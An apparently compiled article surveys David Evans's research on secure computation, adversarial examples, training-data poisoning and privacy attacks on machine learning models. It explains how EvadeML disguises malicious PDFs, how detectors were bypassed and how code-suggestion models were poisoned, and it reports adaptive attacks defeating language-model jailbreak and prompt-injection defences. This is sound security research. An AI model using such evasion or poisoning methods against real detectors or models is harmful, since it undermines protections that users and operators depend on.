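# David Evans on adversarial machine learning and the security and privacy of machine learning systems

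## From software security to secure computation, 1999–2018

David Evans is an American academic who teaches computer science at the University of Virginia, where he heads a research group on security and privacy. He joined the faculty in 1999, immediately after his doctorate at MIT, where he also earned his bachelor's and master's degrees. In 2009 and 2010 he was program co-chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main conferences in computer security. Evans notes in his *Short Bio* that he started the symposium's "Systematization of Knowledge" papers, which review what a research area has established instead of reporting a new result. Two of his later papers, on attacks against models and on privacy, are of this type.

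Evans worked on computer security before he turned to machine learning. The earliest entries on his *Publications* list concern ordinary programs. They begin with LCLint (1994), a tool that checked source code against written specifications, followed by a doctoral thesis on code safety and a 2001 paper with David Larochelle on finding likely buffer overflows, a common type of exploitable bug. In 2005 he and two colleagues examined how well a published defence, instruction set randomization, withstood attacks. In 2008 he was one of four researchers who reverse-engineered the secret cipher on a widely used smart-card chip. His years of looking for ways around other people's protections are a good reason to take his judgement on AI security seriously.

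Evans's group at the University of Virginia belongs to the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the center and the University of Wisconsin leads it. The other members are Berkeley, San Diego and Stanford. The group also takes part in an NSF institute on AI for cyber defence. Evans has testified for the US government as an expert witness on privacy in its case against Google.

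Doctoral students did much of the work published under Evans's name. Yan Huang and Samee Zahur built the group's secure-computation systems. Weilin Xu worked on evading and defending classifiers, Fnu Suya on corrupting training data, and Xiao Zhang on the limits of robustness. Bargav Jayaraman and Anshuman Suri worked on information leaks from models, and Hannah Cyberey on the internal workings of language models.

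### Models, threat models and attacks

A machine learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a developer collects examples, measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. The developer adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the process, often millions of times. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so it can't be checked line by line against a specification, as LCLint did with source code.

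Security researchers judge any system against a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Calling a system "secure" means very little without one. A spam filter, for example, may stop a spammer who can only send messages and see which ones arrive, but fail against a much stronger attacker who has a copy of the filter's parameters.

Attackers have three broad aims against a machine learning model. They may try to fool it while it is in use with an input crafted to produce a wrong answer (an adversarial example), corrupt its training by slipping altered examples into the data (poisoning), or recover the training data from the finished model.

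Evans's first work in this area started from the related problem of how people can compute something from their combined data without showing that data to each other.

### How a garbled circuit works

*Efficient Secure Computation with Garbled Circuits* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of two people who want to know how closely they are related, which seems to require one of them to hand over a genome. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic methods that let them compute the answer without doing so. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in the early 1980s with a toy problem in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing anything else. His garbled-circuit protocol, from the same decade, is still the starting point for many of the fastest systems.

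The two parties, Alice and Bob, first agree on the function they want to compute and express it as a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates (AND, XOR and so on) joined by wires that each carry a 0 or a 1. Alice then "garbles" the circuit. For every wire she picks two long random strings, called labels, one for 0 and the other for 1, and only she knows which is which.

Next she builds an encrypted truth table for each gate. Suppose an AND gate has input wires a and b and output wire c, and write a₀ and a₁ for the two labels on wire a. The table has four rows:

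- c₀ encrypted under a₀ and b₀
- c₀ encrypted under a₀ and b₁
- c₀ encrypted under a₁ and b₀
- c₁ encrypted under a₁ and b₁

Alice shuffles the rows and sends them to Bob. Someone with exactly one label for a and one for b can open exactly one row, which contains a label for c that looks like random noise.

Bob now needs labels for the inputs. Alice sends him the labels for her own input bits, since he cannot tell what they stand for. Bob must not tell Alice what his own bits are, and she must not give him both labels for a wire, or he could open extra rows. They therefore use oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a sender offers two values and the receiver obtains one without learning the other and without the sender learning which one he took. Bob then works through the circuit gate by gate, using each label he uncovers as a key for the next table. At the end, Alice's decoding table turns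 the final labels into ordinary bits.

Bob sees only one label per wire and does not know what it means, so he learns nothing about the intermediate values of the computation. Alice receives only the messages of the oblivious transfer. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) defines this kind of security by comparison with an imaginary world in which everyone gives their inputs to a perfectly trusted party, who returns only the answer. A protocol is secure if an attacker could achieve in that world anything he can achieve in reality.

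The definition does not protect information that the output reveals, even when the protocol works perfectly. If two firms use MPC to add up their payrolls, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's.

The basic protocol also assumes a "semi-honest" threat model, in which both parties follow the instructions but then try to learn extra information from the messages they received. A malicious Alice could garble a different circuit from the one agreed, and Bob would not notice. Protocols that protect against such cheating exist, but they add overhead.

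### From thousands of gates to a billion

For twenty years this was mostly theory. Fairplay, the first notable general-purpose system, appeared in 2004. The largest program its developers reported used 4,383 gates and took over seven seconds to run. Other researchers who tried garbled circuits on realistic inputs ran out of memory, concluded that the method could not scale, and designed special protocols for each problem.

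In *Faster Secure Two-Party Computation Using Garbled Circuits* (2011), Huang, Evans, Jonathan Katz and Lior Malka argued that the problem lay in Fairplay's design rather than in Yao's idea. Earlier systems generated the whole garbled circuit and loaded it into memory before evaluating any of it. The team pipelined the work. Alice sends each table as soon as she makes it, and Bob evaluates the gate once its inputs are ready, then discards the table. Memory use stays almost constant however large the circuit grows. The team also let programmers shape the circuit by hand, for example by using counters with fewer bits where the numbers are small and by leaving to one party any step that needs only that party's data.

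Their largest run computed the edit distance (the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another) between strings of 2,000 and 10,000 symbols. It used 1.29 billion gates, not counting XOR gates, and finished in under 223 minutes on two ordinary desktop machines, at more than 96,000 gates a second. For two 200-character strings over a 256-character alphabet, the computation took 18.4 seconds, down from 534 with the best earlier protocol.

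The most striking speedup, 4,176 times, came from comparing two 900-bit strings, which took 0.051 seconds in total against 213 seconds for a rival system. But the rival was designed to do nearly all its work in a preparation phase, and the gain on the part that runs after preparation was about 16 times. The tests also ran over a local network, used 80-bit labels (128 bits or more is now typical), and assumed semi-honest parties. Still, a general method had beaten protocols that specialists had built for a single task.

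Once memory was no longer the limit, the network became the bottleneck. At three rows of ten bytes per gate, the billion-gate run implies about 39 gigabytes of tables. Cryptographers already had two ways to reduce the amount of data, but the two did not work well together.

One technique, free XOR, let Alice send nothing for XOR gates. She picks a secret string R and makes the two labels on every wire differ by R, so that they are A and A⊕R, where ⊕ means bitwise XOR. To evaluate an XOR gate, Bob XORs the two labels he holds. R cancels when the input bits are equal and remains when they differ, so the result is the correct output label. The other technique was row reduction, in which Alice chooses an output label that makes one row of the table all zeros, so she need not send that row. A stronger version reduced the table to two rows, but it fixed both output labels, so they no longer differed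 by R and free XOR no longer worked. Most systems settled for free XOR and three rows per AND gate.

Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, found a way to have both. They began with an easier object, the half gate, which is an AND gate where one party already knows one of the two inputs. It needs only one row. An ordinary AND gate has two secret inputs, but for any bit r it is true that

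a AND b = (a AND r) ⊕ (a AND (r ⊕ b)).

Alice picks r at random, so she knows an input to the first half. Bob learns r ⊕ b, so he knows an input to the second, but he learns nothing about b because r is random. He needs nothing extra to get r ⊕ b, because each label already carries a marker bit that indicates which row to open, and Alice makes that bit equal to r ⊕ b. An XOR joins the halves without adding any rows, so the total is two rows.

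With 128-bit labels each row takes 16 bytes, so the cost of a million gates is easy to work out:

| Method | A million AND gates | A million XOR gates |
|---|---|---|
| Four rows (classical) | 64 MB | 64 MB |
| Row reduction to three | 48 MB | 48 MB |
| Row reduction to two | 32 MB | 32 MB |
| Free XOR with three rows | 48 MB | 0 |
| Half gates | 32 MB | 0 |

The method requires Bob to perform a second cryptographic operation at each AND gate, but it still saved time in the team's tests. An edit-distance program sent a third less data and ran in 13.2 seconds instead of 17.8. The AES encryption benchmark also sent a third less data but took only 7% less time.

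Zahur and colleagues also proved that no scheme of the kind then in use could garble an AND gate with fewer than two rows, and they wrote that doing better would take a dramatically different approach. Rosulek and Roy presented one in 2021 in *Three Halves Make a Whole*. They cut the labels in half and worked on the pieces separately, which reduced an AND gate to one and a half rows plus five bits, or about 25 MB per million gates. Half gates are still widely used. Acharya, Azari and colleagues count the scheme among the most efficient available in *Securely Instantiating ‘Half Gates’ Garbling in the Standard Model*, which focuses on the assumptions behind its security proof.

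### A guide for people who build things

Evans and colleagues estimated that by 2018 MPC was more than 100,000 times faster than at the time of Fairplay, and they wrote a book to explain what one could now do with it. They wrote for practitioners and for researchers new to the area, and left out formal proofs. The book, which is free to download, covers definitions, the main protocols (including Yao's), implementation tricks, methods for looking up data in memory without revealing which item one wants, and defences against malicious parties.

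The book gives only a few examples of real use. Danish farmers bid for sugar-beet contracts through MPC because they did not want the country's only processor to see their costs. In Estonia, the information technology industry's association wanted to know whether IT students were leaving their degrees for jobs in industry, but privacy law prevented the education and tax records from being combined. A joint computation using MPC found no correlation between working during studies and failing to graduate on time. Employers in Boston pooled salary data through MPC for a study of pay gaps. Without MPC, these calculations probably would not have happened. The book describes the use of MPC as an extra layer of privacy on existing services as still to come.

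They acknowledged several obstacles. Organisations had to trust the software, the people in charge of sensitive data had to understand what they were agreeing to, and somebody had to work out what others might infer from the revealed result. They judged that training machine learning models on large private data sets was not feasible as a generic many-party computation, and pointed to hybrid designs and custom protocols instead.

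### Training a model on data nobody shares

Evans was working on such designs himself, and in 2016 and 2017 he and various co-authors published protocols for combining sparse models and for fitting linear regressions across private data sets. *Distributed Learning without Distress* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2018) then addressed a leak that secure computation does not prevent. When several data owners, such as hospitals, train one model on all their records, MPC can keep each owner's records from the others during training. But they all receive the finished model, which can itself reveal information about the records.

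In the simpler of the paper's two methods, each owner trains a model locally. The owners then combine their models inside a secure computation, which adds random noise once to the combined model before revealing it. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the output. In the second method, the owners train a single model together, and at each step the secure computation sums their gradients and adds noise before releasing the update.

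Adding noise after the owners' models are averaged takes much less noise for the same privacy than adding it to each model beforehand. Suppose ten owners have equally large data sets. A single record belongs to one owner, so it can shift the average by only a tenth as much as it shifts that owner's local model, and a tenth of the noise is enough to hide it. If each owner instead added the full noise before sharing a model, averaging the ten independent draws would reduce the noise only by the square root of ten, a little over three. Less noise makes the model more accurate, and Jayaraman and colleagues found substantial gains in accuracy on real data sets.

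A NeurIPS reviewer of *Distributed Learning without Distress* (2018) thought its gradient method was similar to earlier work by Rajkumar and Agarwal. The paper's guarantees covered only convex problems such as logistic regression, where the error surface has a single valley. Training neural networks is a nonconvex problem, and Wang, Jayaraman, Evans and Quanquan Gu extended the approach to such problems in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2019).

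Without the noise, even flawless cryptography would not protect the people whose data is used. MPC guarantees only that nobody learns more than the output, which here is the model. If the model's parameters carry traces of one patient's record, every recipient gets those traces, just as each firm in the payroll example gets the other's total. Hiding the model and revealing only its predictions does not fully solve the problem either. MPC protocols for private prediction do not hide what the predictions themselves reveal, which is the starting point of *SIGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

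## Fooling and corrupting models, 2016–2024

### Malware that passes as harmless

A PDF file can carry code that exploits a bug in the program that opens it. By 2015 researchers had trained classifiers to recognise such files, and one team reported an accuracy above 99.9%. But nobody had altered the test files to get them past the classifier. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) built EvadeML, a program that makes such alterations.

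A PDF is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts, scripts and metadata. EvadeML starts from a malicious file and produces 48 variants by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting objects, using material from three harmless PDFs. The classifier scores each variant, and a sandbox (an isolated virtual machine) opens it in an old version of Acrobat Reader and records the internet addresses it tries to reach. If these match the original's, the malicious code still works. EvadeML discards the broken variants, favours the working ones with the lowest scores, and changes those again. It stops when a working variant scores below the classifier's threshold, or after 20 generations. This threat model assumes the attacker can see the classifier's scores but not its internals.

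The team targeted two classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost. PDFrate takes a vote among 1,000 decision trees based on properties such as file size and the number of fonts. Hidost checks which of 6,087 structural paths occur in the file. Its designers meant it to resist evasion, and reported that the strongest attack they could conceive raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 in 5,000.

EvadeML successfully disguised all 500 malicious test files against each classifier. On one desktop computer, this took less than six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost. The test used only 500 of the 10,980 files in the archive, mainly because few of the others showed network activity in the sandbox. Malware authors would not have that problem because they know what their own code should do.

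The successful changes showed which patterns the classifiers had learned. Malware authors rarely put text in their files, so most of the malicious training files had no fonts, and PDFrate treated missing fonts as strong evidence that a file was malicious. In one example, adding ordinary pages lowered a file's score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5, without changing the exploit. Inserting a single page object was enough for 155 of the 500 files. PDFrate also counted a JavaScript keyword that Acrobat does not need to run a script. Xu and colleagues concluded that such features are artifacts of the training data, and that a robust detector would need features tied to the harmful behaviour.

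Hidost's design made some difference. Disguises made to fool PDFrate also fooled Hidost for only two files, while those made to fool Hidost also fooled PDFrate for 388, even though the search for them never used PDFrate's scores.

### Feature squeezing and the attacks on it

The group then tried to defend image classifiers, for which an adversarial example is usually a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reasoned that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that the extra detail gives an attacker more ways to alter the image. Their detector runs the classifier on the original input and on simplified copies. For an ordinary image, the predictions should nearly agree. If an attacker's small changes caused the first prediction, simplifying the image should remove them and the prediction should change sharply.

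The team simplified images in three ways. Reducing the bit depth rounds each pixel to fewer possible values, down to pure black and white for handwritten digits. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated specks. Non-local smoothing averages similar patches from different parts of the image. The model's prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each class. For each simplified copy, the detector adds up the absolute differences between its list and the original image's, which gives a score from 0 to 2. It raises an alarm if the largest score exceeds a threshold. The team set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the ordinary images used for tuning triggered it.

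| Dataset | Successful attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 85.9% | 8.3% |

These rates are for known attacks by someone unaware of the detector, and they vary widely by attack. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught only 21% of examples from the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest attacks. The team suspected this was because the method makes larger changes than newer ones. False alarms would also burden a service that is rarely attacked. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, the CIFAR-10 detector would raise nearly sixty false alarms for every correct one.

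An adaptive attack must fool the classifier while keeping its predictions on the original and smoothed images close together. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this against an early version of the detector. They adjusted the pixels to fool the classifier on both images at once and kept only results that scored below the alarm threshold. The attack succeeded with small changes on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried.

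Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code and responded in the final version of their paper, published in 2018. The attack succeeded on 68% of images against their newer MNIST detector, which had a threshold about a hundred times stricter, when any wrong answer counted as a success. Many of the altered digits looked plainly odd. When the team capped the change to any pixel at 0.3 of the full range, a common limit, the success rate fell to 1%. They also tried choosing the black-and-white cutoff at random, which reduced the uncapped rate from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for several cutoffs raised it to 46.5%. They acknowledged that feature squeezing was "not immune to adversarial adaptation" but maintained that it made attacks considerably harder. They ran no adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

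Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, beat the detector by strengthening existing attacks, without tailoring them to it. On MNIST, their best attack on the published detector succeeded at least 97% of the time without clear visual distortion, though it changed some pixels almost from black to white, far beyond the 0.3 cap. On CIFAR-10, much smaller changes were enough. An iterated gradient attack, of a type that Xu's team had tested at a weaker setting, beat the detector on all 100 sampled images without changing any pixel by more than about 7% of its range.

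### What counts as an adversarial example

Evans (2018) questioned the usual definition of the problem in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, a keynote at a San Francisco workshop in May 2018. He compared two definitions. Both require the classifier to put x′, the attacker's version of an original input x, in the wrong class. The first, which fits EvadeML, also requires x′ to behave like x in the way that matters, so the malware must still work, but the two files need not look alike. The second, which most image research uses, also requires the distance between x and x′ to stay below some limit, where distance might mean the largest change to any pixel.

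Evans raised three objections to the distance-based definition. First, any model that divides inputs into classes has boundaries, and a small change can push an input near a boundary across it, so every model has adversarial examples by this definition. Second, the limit on distance restricts the attacker unnaturally. A malware author doesn't care whether the new file has one page or seventy, as long as it evades detection and runs. Third, the definition gives every error the same weight.

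Evans also warned against designing defences around a particular attack, and argued that they should start from a clear threat model. An operator of PDFrate might respond to EvadeML by lowering the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, but EvadeML also found variants that scored below 0.25. Hiding the scores would not help either, because researchers had shown in 2017 that a yes-or-no answer is enough to guide the search.

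Near the end he compared the failure rates that different fields accept. Cryptographers aim to hold an attacker's chance of success to about 2^-128, which has 38 zeros after the decimal point. For system security he gave 2^-32, about one in four billion. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google and one of He's co-authors, later reused the comparison and credited Evans. Carlini's *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* gives 2^-1, or one in two, as the figure for machine learning. Carlini added that a cipher counts as broken once the attacker's chance rises to 2^-127, whereas a machine learning defence counts as broken only when the attack always works.

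The comparison is loose, since the cryptographic figure is the chance of breaking a scheme with limited resources and the machine learning figure is roughly the share of inputs on which an attack works. But the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Carlini also reported that he and his colleagues had re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences between 2018 and 2020, and that attacks reduced the accuracy of all of them to roughly zero. He made an exception for certified defences, which come with a proof, and for adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data.

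Small changes are still worth studying if the aim is to understand model errors. If nobody can see a change to a photograph, the right answer has not changed, so a different output must be a mistake. Researchers can therefore count millions of such mistakes without asking people to label the pictures again. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on altered images carrying the attacker's wrong labels, and it still did well on ordinary test images. The invisible patterns must therefore have been useful for telling the classes apart, much as missing fonts really were common in the malware collection. This research does not require an attacker, and Evans objects only to treating its results as evidence of security.

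Two later papers from his group addressed weaknesses in the standard definition. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Xiao Zhang and Evans weighted errors by how harmful they are and trained classifiers to resist the most harmful ones. For language, Chen, Ji and Evans distinguished two opposite errors in *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022). A "fickle" model changes its answer when a small edit preserves the meaning, while an "obstinate" model keeps its answer when a small edit reverses the meaning. They found that standard adversarial training against fickleness can make obstinacy worse, and proposed a method that trains against both.

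### Does the data make robust classifiers impossible?

Adversarial training reduces errors under attack but leaves many. According to one theory, no method could do much better because of concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. In a concentrated space, almost every point lies close to any region of noticeable size.

Suppose that points are drawn from a standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and that a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. However those errors are spread out, at least 99% of all points lie within 4.65 units of one. A typical point lies about 55 units from the centre, so that distance is only about 8% as long. An attacker could therefore turn nearly any input into an error with a modest change.

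More generally, let E be a region that contains at least a share α of the data, and let E_r be the set of all points within distance r of E. The concentration function h(α, r) is the smallest share of the data that E_r can contain, over all choices of E. A classifier's errors form such a region, so the intrinsic robustness of classifiers with an error rate of at least α is 1 − h(α, r).

If images were as concentrated as the bell curve, the search for robust classifiers would be nearly hopeless. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found a way to check this with real datasets. Their program searches for an error region that grows as little as possible when expanded by r. It considers only certain shapes, such as everything outside a set of boxes, because if it allowed arbitrary shapes, results from a finite sample would be a poor guide to the full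 distribution. Errors could be arranged at least as favourably as in any region the program finds, so the result is a lower bound on intrinsic robustness.

For CIFAR-10, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, the best bound from this approach was about 82%. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, raised it to above 93%. They searched over half-spaces, which are the regions on one side of a flat cut. Half-spaces are known to be the best shape for the standard bell curve, and a simple formula gives the distance from any image to the cut. The new method also needed about a tenth as much data to settle on an answer.

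Concentration therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that makes a few ordinary errors but stays correct on more than 93% of CIFAR-10 images under any attack within the limit. The record that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set in 2024 was only 74% under the same limit. The distribution of the images can't explain the difference, so the training methods, the models or the amount of data are more likely causes.

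The bound shows only that a favourable arrangement of errors exists. Prescott and colleagues did not produce a classifier with that arrangement, and learning one may be much harder or even infeasible. The calculation also ignores the labels. Zhang and Evans found in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) that good classifiers tend to err on images whose correct label is uncertain. A region chosen only because it expands slowly may contain few such images. Bartoldson's team estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object. The achievable limit may therefore be somewhat below 93%, but it is still far above 74%.

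### Corrupting the training data

Poisoning is a practical threat because many developers train on data from sources they don't control, and an attacker may need to supply only a small fraction of it. Most earlier attacks searched directly for the training examples that would do the most damage. In the University of Virginia group's model-targeted attack, as the group explains on its blog, the attacker first chooses a corrupted model that does what he wants, then looks for training examples that will lead the developer to produce it.

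Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) described the method in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. The attacker trains a model on the data so far and finds the permitted example on which this model does worst compared with the target model. He adds that example, retrains, and repeats. For convex problems such as logistic regression, the team proved that the trained model gets as close as desired to any attainable target, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of poisoned examples. They also gave a minimum number of poisoned examples any attack needs to reach a given target, so a defender can tell when an attack is near the best possible.

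Some datasets are hard to poison even without a defence. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied attacks that aim only to raise the error rate of linear classifiers. They proved that, for normally distributed data, such attacks achieve little when the classes lie far apart, each class varies little, and the rules on acceptable data let the attacker insert few extreme examples. This largely explained why the best known attacks ruined models trained on some standard datasets but barely affected those trained on others. The result does not cover neural networks or attacks with a narrower aim.

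Attacks with narrow aims can be more dangerous than broader ones. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2024) planted files in the training data of models that suggest code to programmers, so that the models suggested insecure code in chosen situations. Scanners that look for known insecure patterns would not reliably have caught these files.

### How to judge an attack

Someone attacking a commercial service usually can't see the model's parameters and has to learn from its answers. The number of queries such a black-box attack needs depends heavily on the choice of image. In his keynote, Evans presented tests of one attack that needed about 60,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image on average, but only about 16,000 for the 20 easiest images. An attacker who needs just a few successes and can choose among many images will therefore need far fewer queries than average.

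Comparisons between attacks can also mislead. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) sorted published attacks by what they assume the attacker has: scores for every class, the top few scores or only the final label; unlimited queries or none; and more or less data for training a substitute model. Papers often compared attacks that made different assumptions. In one case, the team added substitute models to an older, apparently weaker attack, and the result overturned a newer paper's claim that its attack was better. They also found that some realistic settings, such as access to only the top few scores, had received little attention, so a defence that holds up in tests may still fail against an attack that hasn't been tried.

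Newer systems still have this problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 recent defences for language models. Some were meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers, others to stop hidden instructions in a document from taking over the model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team's adaptive attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

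## What trained models reveal about their data, 2018–2026

Evans and his students spent much of the period after 2018 measuring how much a trained model reveals about the records it was trained on. The standard defence is differential privacy, which the group had already used to train models across several data owners. The protection it gives depends on the parameter ε.

### What ε buys

Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

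Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The δ is a small allowance for failure, and setting it to 0 simplifies the arithmetic. An attacker might inspect a model and guess whether a certain patient's record was in the training data. If S is the set of models that would make him answer yes, his true-positive rate (how often he says yes when the record was there) is at most e^ε times his false-positive rate (how often he says yes when it wasn't). At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which rules out very little.

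Differentially private training consists of many noisy steps, and each uses up some of the privacy budget, ε. The simplest accounting adds the ε of every step. With newer methods, such as Rényi differential privacy, developers can prove a smaller total for the same noise. Jayaraman and Evans (2019) pointed out in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* that the actual privacy depends only on the noise. A developer who uses the tighter accounting to add less noise at the same ε therefore gets a more accurate model that also leaks more.

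They trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on 10,000 records each from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and Purchase-100, a set of shopping records sorted into 100 buying styles. They varied ε from 0.01 to 1,000 and compared each model's accuracy with that of a model trained without noise. On CIFAR-100, the neural network at ε = 100 lost about 24% of its accuracy under the best accounting methods and 91% under simple addition. No method fully matched the noiseless network's accuracy, even at ε = 1,000. Logistic regression on the same photographs came close to its noiseless accuracy at ε = 50.

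They measured leakage by running published attacks and subtracting each attack's false-positive rate from its true-positive rate. One attack, by Yeom and colleagues, labels a record as training data if the model's error on it is below the average training error. The guarantee then in use capped the leakage score at e^ε − 1. Above an ε of about 0.7, that cap exceeds 1, the highest possible score, so it no longer limits the score. Yet at ε = 1,000, the Yeom attack scored only 0.40 on the CIFAR-100 network and about 0.10 on the logistic regression.

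The noise doesn't explain the second figure, because the attack was right only 56% of the time against a logistic regression trained without noise. The neural network is a better test because it had memorised its training photographs (100% accuracy on them, 17% on new ones). Without noise, the attack correctly identified 7,716 of the 10,000 members with 94% precision, a leakage score of about 0.72. So an amount of noise that gave no useful guarantee still made the attack much less effective.

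Jayaraman and Evans concluded that, for complex tasks, a developer could have a useful model or a meaningful privacy guarantee but not both. Their setting was hard because they had no pre-trained model to start from and used small training sets, which require more noise to hide one record. The gap between the leakage the guarantee allows and the leakage measured may arise because the guarantee is too pessimistic or because the attacks are too weak. Jayaraman and Evans warned that attacks will keep improving.

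### How often an accusation is right

Researchers usually tested membership inference on equal numbers of members and non-members. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues objected that attackers rarely face such an even split. For example, if the training data lists the patients a hospital admitted during an epidemic, the non-members are everyone else in the city, and they far outnumber the patients.

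Take an attack that flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members. Among 1,000 of each, it flags 100 members and 10 non-members, so 91% of its accusations are right. With 10,000 non-members it flags 100 people from each group, and only half its accusations are right. At a hundred to one, the figure is 9%. In general, if there are γ non-members for every member,

precision = TPR / (TPR + γ · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. The leakage score from the 2019 experiments is the same in all three cases, so it can badly overstate the danger.

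The team also built two attacks for an attacker who cares about precision. Merlin adds a little random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the model's error goes up. Training pushes the error down on the training records, so a member tends to be near a local minimum, where almost any small change raises the error. For a non-member, a small change is about as likely to lower the error as to raise it. Morgan flags a record only if Merlin's count is high and the error itself falls within a chosen range. The lower limit of that range excludes easy records, which can have very low error even if they are non-members. On an enlarged version of the shopping data, about 960 of 10,000 non-members had an error of zero, so the Yeom attack's false-positive rate could not go below about 10%.

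The best precision each attack reached on that data, against a network trained without privacy noise, was:

| Non-members per member | Yeom | Shokri | Merlin | Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 93% | 98% |
| 2 | 58% | 62% | 84% | 99% |
| 10 | 21% | 33% | 70% | 98% |

The Shokri attack trains imitation models to learn how a model's confidence differs between records used in its training and other records. The Morgan attack achieves its high precision by labeling very few people as members of the training data. In the balanced test, it identified about one in a thousand members. The risk was small for most customers, but an average over all of them would have hidden the few whose membership an attacker could infer with near certainty.

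### Guessing a missing field

In attribute inference, an attacker who has most of a person's record tries to infer the rest, such as their ethnicity. Imputation, which statisticians have used since the 1970s, fills in missing fields without attacking a trained model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared the two on Texas hospital records and US census data.

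For the published attacks, the answer to "Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?" was mostly yes. In three of four tests, three of the four attacks Jayaraman and Evans tried did no better than always guessing the most common value. The fourth combined the model's confidence with imputation and performed about as well as imputation alone.

They then gave the attacker the more realistic goal of picking, from 10,000 hospital patients, the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. Random picks would be right 28% of the time. They also introduced a white-box attack, in which the attacker looks inside the model for the neurons whose activity best tracks the sensitive value. An attacker with 5,000 similar records of his own was right 62% of the time by imputation and 64% when he added the white-box attack, a difference within the margin of error. With only 50 records, imputation fell to 24%, worse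 than chance, but the combined attack was still right 50% of the time because the attacker could get from the model the knowledge of the population that he lacked.

Removing the most exposed records and retraining the model did little to stop the attack, and differential privacy did not help much either. The attack exploits patterns across all patients, so it works even on people who were never in the training data.

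### Learning about the whole population

Sometimes the sensitive information is about the population the training data came from. In *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, Suri and Evans (2021) gave the example of a company's spam filter. Near the end of a financial quarter, an outsider who could tell that 80% of the filter's training emails were negative in tone, rather than 50%, might guess that business was going badly.

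They defined the attack as a game. The trainer flips a coin to choose between two versions of a population, draws a dataset from it and trains a model. The attacker sees the model and guesses which version the data came from. Some pairs of populations are much easier to tell apart than others, so they converted each result into the number of records an ideal attacker would have to draw directly from the population to do equally well. Guessing correctly 95% of the time corresponds to about 3 records when the two populations are 50% and 100% women, but about 42 when they are 50% and 52% women.

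In this two-way game, the typical leak was equivalent to less than one record for census records and celebrity photographs, about six for hand X-rays, and about 31 for a network of academic citations. When the attacker instead estimated the share of women in the X-ray data directly, the leak was equivalent to about 269 records, which corresponds to an error of about three percentage points if the true share is half. The attack behind that estimate trains hundreds of models for comparison. Another attack, which needs far less computation, runs the target model on two test sets, one from each version of the population, and picks the version on which the model is more accurate. It often did about as well as the kind that trains many models.

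### One framework for five risks

By 2022 papers were using the same names for slightly different attacks. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a review that Evans and Suri wrote with researchers at Microsoft, put five risks into a common form. The five are membership inference, attribute inference, distribution inference (which the review calls property inference), reconstruction of training records, and the game behind differential privacy. In that game, the attacker picks two datasets that differ in one record and must say which one the model was trained on.

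Each game specifies what the attacker sees, who picks the target and what counts as winning. A randomly picked target measures the average risk, while a target the attacker picks measures the worst case. The score compares his success with what he could manage without the model:

advantage = (success rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

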